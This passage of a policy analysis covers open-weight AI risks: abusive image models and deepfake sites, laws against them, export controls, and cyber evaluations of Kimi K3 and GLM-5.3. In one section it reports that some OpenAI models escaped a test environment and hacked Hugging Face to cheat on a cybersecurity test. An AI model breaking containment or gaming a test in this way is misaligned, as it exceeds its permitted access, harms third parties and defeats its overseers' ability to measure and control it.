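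Wang and colleagues found that four developers had invented a cruder method, putting 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of their image models. If someone copied a model along with its description, the developers could find the copy by searching the web for the phrases, and a site with strict political censorship might delete it automatically. The method stops working if the copier edits the phrases out.

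Even a perfect provenance tool would only identify where a model came from. A company might use it to work out which safety tests to repeat, and a court might use it to help decide whether the developer or a modifier introduced a fault, but it wouldn't show who is running the model at home.

### Abusive images and training data

Sexual images of children, and of adults who haven't consented, are among the best-documented harms from open models. They have led to action at every stage, from training data to finished images, so they are a practical test of lifecycle rules.

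Early versions of the open image model Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to web images and their captions. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that over 3,000 of its entries pointed to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 suspect links removed.

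Removing the images from the dataset was worthwhile in itself because they recorded the abuse of real children, but it couldn't change models that developers had already trained. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from Hugging Face at about the same time, but other people had already copied it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) later recorded more than three million monthly downloads of the model on the same site.

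A model trained on data without abusive images can still make new ones, because it can combine what it learned from ordinary photographs of children and from legal pornography. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to leave out nearly all sexual images or nearly all images of children. Stability AI filtered explicit images much more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but users could keep the older version or fine-tune the new one.

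This is consistent with the experiments on language models, in which filtering worked better for specialised knowledge than for behaviour a model can learn from ordinary material. Pictures of nudity are easy to find, and nudity is not specialised knowledge. To make a model depict a particular person, a modifier usually trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that changes how the model behaves. Hawkins and colleagues found that this could take as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The original developer cannot filter out pictures that a modifier adds later.

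### Image models on sharing sites

Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, for models tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with almost 15 million downloads. Most of the models whose names and descriptions they checked were for making realistic images of identifiable people. Some of these people were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The "Celebrity" tag doesn't prove that a model was for sexual images, although 14.5% of the models were also tagged "sexy".

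Researchers labelled 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of these, 2,081 were designed to depict identifiable people, and about 96% of those targeted women. The model cards contained no sign that any of the people had consented.

Each site's rules seem to have affected how many of these models it hosted. They made up about 18% of the Civitai sample but only 4% of the Hugging Face sample. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people on its pages, but it didn't clearly prohibit models that could produce them, provided the sample images were not sexual. Civitai also allowed users to offer payment for new models. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that some requests for models of real people carried a notice allowing only non-sexual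 images and non-commercial use. Civitai couldn't enforce either condition once a customer had downloaded the model. The two sites also attract different users, so rules may explain only part of the difference.

Civitai was much stricter about children. Hawkins and colleagues found no model there for photorealistic images of minors, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised to produce child abuse material. Wang and colleagues later labelled 1,105 models across their eight sites as offering sexual images of minors. Their category also covers images that aren't photorealistic, and a language model assigned the labels based on each model's description, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that a repository can keep the clearest violations off its pages while similar models remain available elsewhere.

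Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large number of its models appeared on the archive site. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy may have led developers to move, but the archive may have copied the models in bulk before Civitai could delete them. The archive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed, about 12% of the archive's models in the study. The new rules had little effect on uploads of the kinds of model the study covered, which fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

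In May 2025 Civitai went further and banned models of real people. A year later, Wang and colleagues found only 935 such models across all eight sites. The ban probably removed many models from public view, but comparing this figure with Hawkins and colleagues' 2024 count of 34,439 can't show how many. Hawkins and colleagues counted every model with a certain tag, whereas Wang and colleagues used a limited set of search terms and counted only models that openly advertised a restricted purpose.

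### Paid services

Many people who make fake nude images use a "nudify" site, where they upload a photograph of someone and pay for the result, instead of downloading a model. The site's operator can use open weights without the original developer knowing. But the operator still needs a web address, a hosting company and a way to take payments, and authorities and companies can act on all three.

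In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California, though customers could go to others.

Wang and colleagues found other businesses that depend on outside companies. One group of 668 models carried advertisements for a service that made new models to order and had completed 914 commissions. Two commercial services offered 3,930 of the models in the study through an API, so customers could use them without downloading them. Wang and colleagues recommend that such services check models before offering them and run their own safety filters.

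Payment companies have had mixed results. Card processors withdrew from Civitai in 2025, around the time the site banned models of real people. Civitai then turned to cryptocurrency, which *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites as an example of how sites adapt. A business that survives the loss of card payments can still lose casual customers.

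### Laws against making and sharing the images

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request. A week after the House of Representatives passed the bill, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, closed because a service provider had cut it off.

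Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other forums, using data from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared sections for deepfakes or AI-generated pornography with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections whose trend had been similar before the bill passed. They used the difference afterwards to estimate the combined effect of the law and the closure.

Activity rose instead of falling. One forum had about 737 more posts a week than expected in its deepfake section, and 111 more newly active contributors. Another had 103 more posts a week tagged as AI-generated. A request section on the anonymous forum 4chan also grew faster than expected. Of 1,000 requests sampled there, 86% asked for fake sexual images, mostly of private individuals such as classmates, colleagues and partners.

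The study is good evidence that closing one large site didn't end the activity, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the increase. Activity on the first forum began to rise before the House vote, at about the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Image generators were also improving, which would increase posts in the deepfake sections more than in the others. The study ended before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule, so it mainly tests the effect of the threat of enforcement. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the forums were taking images down.

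In Britain, it is also illegal to adapt a model to make child abuse images or to distribute such a model, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting. Developing one that makes hyperrealistic images is punishable by up to five years in prison. This is both a release restriction and a lifecycle rule, but it applies only to models adapted for abuse, so general-purpose image models remain legal.

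The EU has moved more slowly on criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes made without consent, but gives them until June 2027. Legislators were still negotiating new rules on AI-generated child abuse material in March 2026, according to the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026). The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added a prohibition that covers abusive images, but it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect.

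### Whether abuse has fallen

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child abuse material online and works to have it removed. According to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), it identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos grew fastest. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports 3,440 videos in 2025, and the percentage increase it gives implies that there were only 13 in 2024.

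*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These figures exclude videos, so they can't be compared directly with the 8,029 figure.

Children are also reporting more fake images of themselves. A British service that helps under-18s remove sexual images received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. However, CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that some may involve ordinary image editing instead of AI.

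The IWF counts what its analysts find, which depends partly on where they look and how many analysts it has. Its totals don't separate images made with open models from those made with closed ones, and they can't include images that offenders never share. The totals are therefore an incomplete measure of abuse, but they show no sign that it is falling.

The measured reductions are limited to particular datasets, platforms and sites. LAION removed links from a dataset, Civitai blocked some models, and several nudify sites closed. Most of these reductions came at the distribution and service stages, where a company could refuse an upload or lose its hosting. None of the evidence shows a fall in total abuse. The measures may still have slowed its growth, but nobody has shown that lifecycle rules are enough to address this harm.

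### From frequent harms to a single secret attack

Rules on distribution and services are relatively well suited to dealing with abusive images, because many offenders want an audience, customers or power over a victim, all of which expose them to other people. Someone who sells images needs a way to receive money. If a teenager shares a fake image of a classmate, the classmate can complain, and a platform can remove the image even if nobody knows which model made it.

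Private use is much harder to detect. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. They found him because Instagram reported his account after he sent images to a boy there. If he had kept everything on his own computer, they might never have known. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, ruling that the US constitution protects possession of obscene material at home when it doesn't depict real children. The government appealed, and the charges for producing and distributing the images remained.

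Authorities have fewer chances to intervene before a biological attack than they do with image abuse. The attackers need no audience or paying customers beforehand, and no victim can complain until the attack has happened. They may expose themselves when they buy materials or recruit help, but they can use the model in private. Experience with image abuse is therefore weak evidence of how well lifecycle rules would prevent a biological attack.

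A made-up example shows why the same measure can give such different results. Suppose a repository removes a model after 1,000 downloads, preventing another 9,000 people from downloading it, and none of them finds another copy. If all 10,000 people were equally likely to make abusive images, the removal would prevent about 90% of the abuse. Suppose also that, on average, one downloader in 5,000 would use the model for a mass attack. The removal would then reduce the chance that at least one attacker has the model from about 86% to about 18%.

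That would be a large improvement, though 18% would still be far too high. But the 18% figure assumes that attackers give up as easily as everyone else. If every would-be attacker searched until they found another copy, the chance would remain 86%, even if the removal stopped most ordinary abuse.

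## What attempts to restrict or delay release have shown

Taking a model down after publication is least effective against the most determined attackers, who will search for other copies. Release restrictions are meant to work before anyone outside the developer has the weights. The US and Chinese governments have both considered restrictions, but there is no public record of either blocking the release of a general-purpose open-weight model. The evidence comes from related cases: an export rule that was withdrawn before it applied, an order against two closed models, a threat of sanctions, and developers who delayed their own releases.

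### The export rule that exempted open weights

In 2023 President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, to study the risks of open weights. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The NTIA recommended not restricting open weights for now, collecting evidence about their risks, and staying ready to act if the evidence changed. This approach kept the benefits of openness, but evidence collected by monitoring a released model can only inform decisions about later models.

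On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As Gomes points out, the rule excluded models with public weights, which left most open development outside it. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something as good. Every stronger open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models the rule covered.

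Under the exemption, a company might have needed a licence to send a closed model's weights to one foreign data centre, but it could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Nobody therefore knows whether the rule would have kept closed weights from rival states. It was never meant to restrict open weights.

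### Three weeks without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of 12 June 2026 on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Cody (2026) recounts in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

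Cody concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the order also gave the government leverage. It ended with the administration using its power over access to obtain better safeguards on a service, which is a lifecycle measure. A power to restrict can make lifecycle rules more effective even if the government seldom uses it for long.

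The legal basis for the controls was uncertain. Lawyers disagreed about whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discusses the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

For open weights, the same order would have amounted to a ban on publication, and it would have had to come before the release.

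The case also shows that a clumsy restriction can harm people it isn't aimed at, since paying customers lost a service for weeks. But the government could correct this mistake by lifting the order, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken release. This favours a short delay when the evidence is unclear, as long as somebody is obliged to end it.

### Kimi K3 and the threatened sanctions

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July, which gave the US government eleven days' notice. The White House accused the company of distilling American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

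The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used the interval to test the model and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses, where a full attack takes 32 steps. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the evaluators gave K3 initial access to the network and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. It did much worse at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 produced no full exploits, while the leading American models produced them in 20 of 41 tasks.

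Before K3's weights came out, two governments knew that the model could sometimes attack a small, badly defended network by itself, but neither could order Moonshot to wait. The company released the weights under a custom licence, and the threat of sanctions had no visible effect on its plans.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any Chinese model developers over distillation. Uren had thought it almost certain that the administration would blacklist some Chinese companies. Zhou describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models, and technical measures by companies such as Anthropic to prevent distillation.

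Lobbying may help explain the restraint. MacCarthy says the campaign that included the industry letter Nvidia organised in July was aimed at officials' hints of export controls on Chinese open models. The administration also faced pressure to restrict open models. Uren relays a claim by one anonymous source close to the administration that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies ask it to ban open-weight models.

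Sanctions over distillation might not have prevented models like K3. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. The voluntary federal review of new models deals more directly with safety, but it reportedly excludes open-weight models.

In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. The proposed restrictions would limit who uses the weights in the United States without stopping anyone from publishing them.

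### Z.AI's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a developer holding back weights because of a specific danger. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

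Z.AI's own results, from its *GLM-5.3* model card (2026), explain the caution:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the two closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Still, it scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on ExploitBench and more than three times as high on ExploitGym.

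GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.AI says that all of the improvement came from training after pretraining, and that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Because GLM-5.3 needed no new pretraining run, it poses a problem for any restriction that depends on pretraining compute. Withholding GLM-5.3 would also have a limited effect, because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public and another well-equipped team could have tried to train them in the same direction.

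It is hard to judge what the two weeks achieved. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software. But security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and users then have to install the update. The model card describes the benchmarks in detail, but not what the safety testing found or what Z.AI changed as a result.

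*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares Z.AI's two-week release delay with the policies of closed developers. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, and this requirement has no end date.

### What China might restrict

Since most of the largest open models are Chinese, the Chinese government could affect their supply more than any other government. Uren cites early reports in July that it was considering export controls on new open-weight models. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing models, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

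Releasing open-weight models has served China well by putting Chinese technology into products around the world and winning attention for start-ups that need investors and staff. It also helps companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown on open models, because Chinese internet users already face identity checks and surveillance. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger.

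Meanwhile some companies are restricting themselves. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describe three levels, which the company assigns separately for each risk:

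- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual safety evaluation.
- **L2:** the model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the closed frontier. It needs further analysis and mitigation, and an internal ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release.
- **L3:** the model matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek can publish the weights only with documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below its red lines.

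DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is better than testing the hosted service and then publishing the weights. But the boundary between L1 and L2 rises as rivals release better open models. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a rival first releases an open model that scores 75, the same DeepSeek model becomes L1, although it is no less dangerous.

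The committee's members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The policy is only days old, so outsiders cannot yet check how strictly the committee applies it.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

None of these episodes involved a binding ban on publishing an open model, so they can't show how many people would evade one or how many would give up. The 2025 rule never applied, the June order concerned hosted models, the sanctions were only threatened, and Z.AI delayed its release by choice.

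The publicly known cases are also likely to be a biased sample. Companies announce models that they delay and then publish, but they have little reason to announce a model that they decide to withhold. If companies often withhold models without saying so, voluntary restraint has achieved more than the public record suggests.

Attacks are also hard to count. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August used open-source AI agents. This is evidence of misuse, but open-source agents can also run on closed models, and one attack doesn't show what a restriction would have prevented. A few months without reported attacks after the release of GLM-5.3 would not show that the release was safe either, because victims may take months to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used.

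### How far open models trail the frontier

The value of a delay depends partly on how long defenders have already had access to an equally capable closed model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated this lag in July 2026 by matching each open model to the closed model it most resembled and counting the months between their releases.

One evaluation used two kinds of test. The first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. The tasks ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

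The second kind was the simulated company network later used for Kimi K3, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

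The estimated lag of four to seven months comes from one institute's tests of two open models. The institute thinks it may slightly underestimate what the open models can do, because it did not try to get the best out of them. But two closed models made unusually large gains in April 2026, and the institute does not claim that open models will match those gains as quickly. Later figures from Z.AI show that the lag also depends on the task, with GLM-5.3 having caught up with Fable 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them.

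Cost may matter as much as the lag. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### What the time is worth to defenders

In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded this trend. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open models can if open models lag by four months, and about 2.8 times as long if they lag by seven. During a two-week delay, task length grows by only about 7%.

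A lag between closed and open models helps defenders if they use it to fix flaws. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders can use it from the first day. The next table uses invented numbers to show how many flaws are still unpatched when an equally good open model arrives, if defenders halve the total every month or every three months.

| Months before the open model arrives | Flaws left, halving every month | Flaws left, halving every three months |
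|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 63 | 397 |
| 4.5 | 44 | 354 |
| 7 | 8 | 198 |

The existing four-month lag gives people time to make most of the repairs without any restriction. Delaying the open model another two weeks adds fewer than 20 repairs if patching is fast and 43 if it is slow. A three-month delay adds about 55 if patching is fast and about 199 if it is slow. Longer delays are therefore most valuable for systems that people patch slowly, such as hospital equipment and industrial controls.

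This calculation overstates the benefit of delay if an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. It also assumes that defenders have access to the closed model. Small organisations may not, in which case the lag helps them only if their software suppliers find and fix the flaws.

The calculation also doesn't carry over to biology, because weaknesses in the human immune system can't be fixed in four months. A delay could give governments time to stockpile protective equipment or require DNA manufacturers to screen orders, but these measures usually take years. For biological risks, a restriction would have to last much longer than any developer has so far been willing to wait.

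### When closed models refused to help

An incident in July 2026 showed that restrictions can hinder the victims of a cyberattack. During a cybersecurity test, some OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat. OpenAI had turned off their safeguards to see what the models could do. Uren recounts that Hugging Face then tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but those models' safeguards blocked the work. The investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the providers could not tell whether they were victims or attackers.

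Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and used it to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to determine what had happened and which passwords and keys the intruder had touched. The company said this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept sensitive data, including details of the attack, on the company's own machines.

The example is strong, even though Hugging Face depends on open models for its business and so had a reason to publicise the story. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model for cyber tasks that the UK AI Security Institute had tested by then, so a restriction based on hacking ability might well have prevented its release. The attacking models were closed, so a rule on open weights would not have stopped them.

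Closed developers could reduce this burden on defenders by approving them for access in advance. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programmes give leading security firms and researchers access to powerful cyber models. But a company that has just been hacked can't wait weeks for approval, and one that must keep its data in-house can't use a hosted model at all. A restriction with a good programme for defenders would therefore hinder them less than an outright ban, but it would still hinder some of them.

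The same qualities help attackers, because a criminal can also run GLM-5.2 privately and ask it to study a stolen log. Uren expects that open models will soon be capable of attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

### What a ban in one country leaves available

The timing of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gives a rough idea of how long a restriction on one model might matter. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on 27 July, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 on 28 August. In Z.AI's tests, GLM-5.3 was better than K3 at both finding and exploiting flaws. Blocking K3 alone would have made attackers wait about a month for a stronger open model.

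Blocking GLM-5.3 alone would have done little to hinder people looking for software flaws, because DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, about a point below GLM-5.3. A block could have delayed access to the more dangerous skill of exploiting those flaws until another developer caught up. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while none of the other Chinese models that Z.AI compared scored above 40%.

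An American ban on open weights would have affected none of these models. It would have applied to companies such as Thinking Machines and OpenAI, which tested gpt-oss under adversarial training before publishing it. Their users could have turned to Chinese models, some with weaker safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks but answered when asked a few more times. A ban could therefore move legitimate users to less-tested models and leave malicious users with much the same choice as before.

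Restricting open releases would do little to keep AI capability from China, because Chinese developers already produce the strongest open models. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. An earlier article in Just Security predicted that controls on open models would be porous and would reduce American influence. It argued instead for choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

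A joint restriction by the US and Chinese governments could bind 19 of the 27 publishers of very large open models that Jernite and colleagues counted, including the developers of nearly all the models discussed here. The other eight could still publish, and some developers might move, but an equivalent to a restricted model would probably take more than a month to appear.

### Who could enforce a restriction

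Repositories are the obvious place to start enforcing a restriction on a foreign model. Hugging Face could remove GLM-5.3 from its site within minutes, but the model was downloaded there about 410,000 times in a month, and other people have uploaded 37 compressed versions. Automated systems often download the same files repeatedly, so the download figure isn't a count of users, but copies are clearly widespread. ModelScope, a repository Alibaba runs in China, would not have to obey an American order.

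Hardware requirements give enforcers a better opportunity. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and KIberblick, a German AI site, puts the minimum memory for running it at 217 gigabytes (*GLM-5.3*, 2026). That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed version, and compressing a model that much usually makes it worse. Few people own a machine with that much memory, so enforcement would depend heavily on cloud companies. They could refuse to offer the model by name and check customers who rent large machines. They would find it harder to recognise a renamed or modified copy without inspecting what customers run, which business customers would resist.

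Many companies host open models. The UK AI Security Institute used hosts other than the original developers for its tests. A rule that covered only the three largest American cloud companies would leave attackers with many other hosts to use.

A ban on Chinese models would be easiest to enforce against corporate users. A company such as Airbnb keeps contracts and records of the software it uses, answers to auditors and has a great deal to lose, so a procurement ban could achieve high compliance. Such companies are unlikely to use the models for attacks, however. Removing Chinese models from American businesses might reduce dependence on China or the risk of hidden flaws, but it would do almost nothing to stop criminals who download the same weights. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) instead proposes making Chinese models pass the same mandatory safety tests as any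 others.

### Export law and free speech

American export rules generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction. The exclusion was written for research papers, books and public software, and openly published weights fit it fairly well. The Commerce Department could make an exception for weights, though it would work only on people who have not yet published them. The department has already made one such exception, for files that let a machine produce a gun, which remain controlled even when someone posts them online.

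The Entity List has a different limitation. It mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company, such as chips or software, and an American who downloads Moonshot's weights from a public site supplies nothing to Moonshot. Listing the company might still deter businesses from using its models, because their lawyers would advise caution, but a law written for the purpose would be a more secure basis for a ban.

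A ban on Americans publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), an appeals court ruled that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government could not require its author to get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did, not any ideas it expressed.

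Weights seem closer to the DVD program. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read 753 billion numbers, and a government that restricts a model for its hacking ability is concerned with what the model does. But researchers do study weights to understand how models work, and a court might be suspicious of a rule that let officials withhold a model because of its answers.

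The government would also need a different justification for excluding Chinese models than the one it used against TikTok. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market, largely because of the personal data the app collected. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers need not send any data to China.

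If courts treat weights as speech, a licensing system could still survive with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and, to stop a film, to go to court and prove that it was unprotected speech. A similar rule for weights would favour short, fixed delays, after which the government would have to present evidence or let the developer publish. That would suit a review lasting a few weeks, like Z.AI's, but would be much harder to reconcile with a requirement that developers prove a model safe before releasing it.
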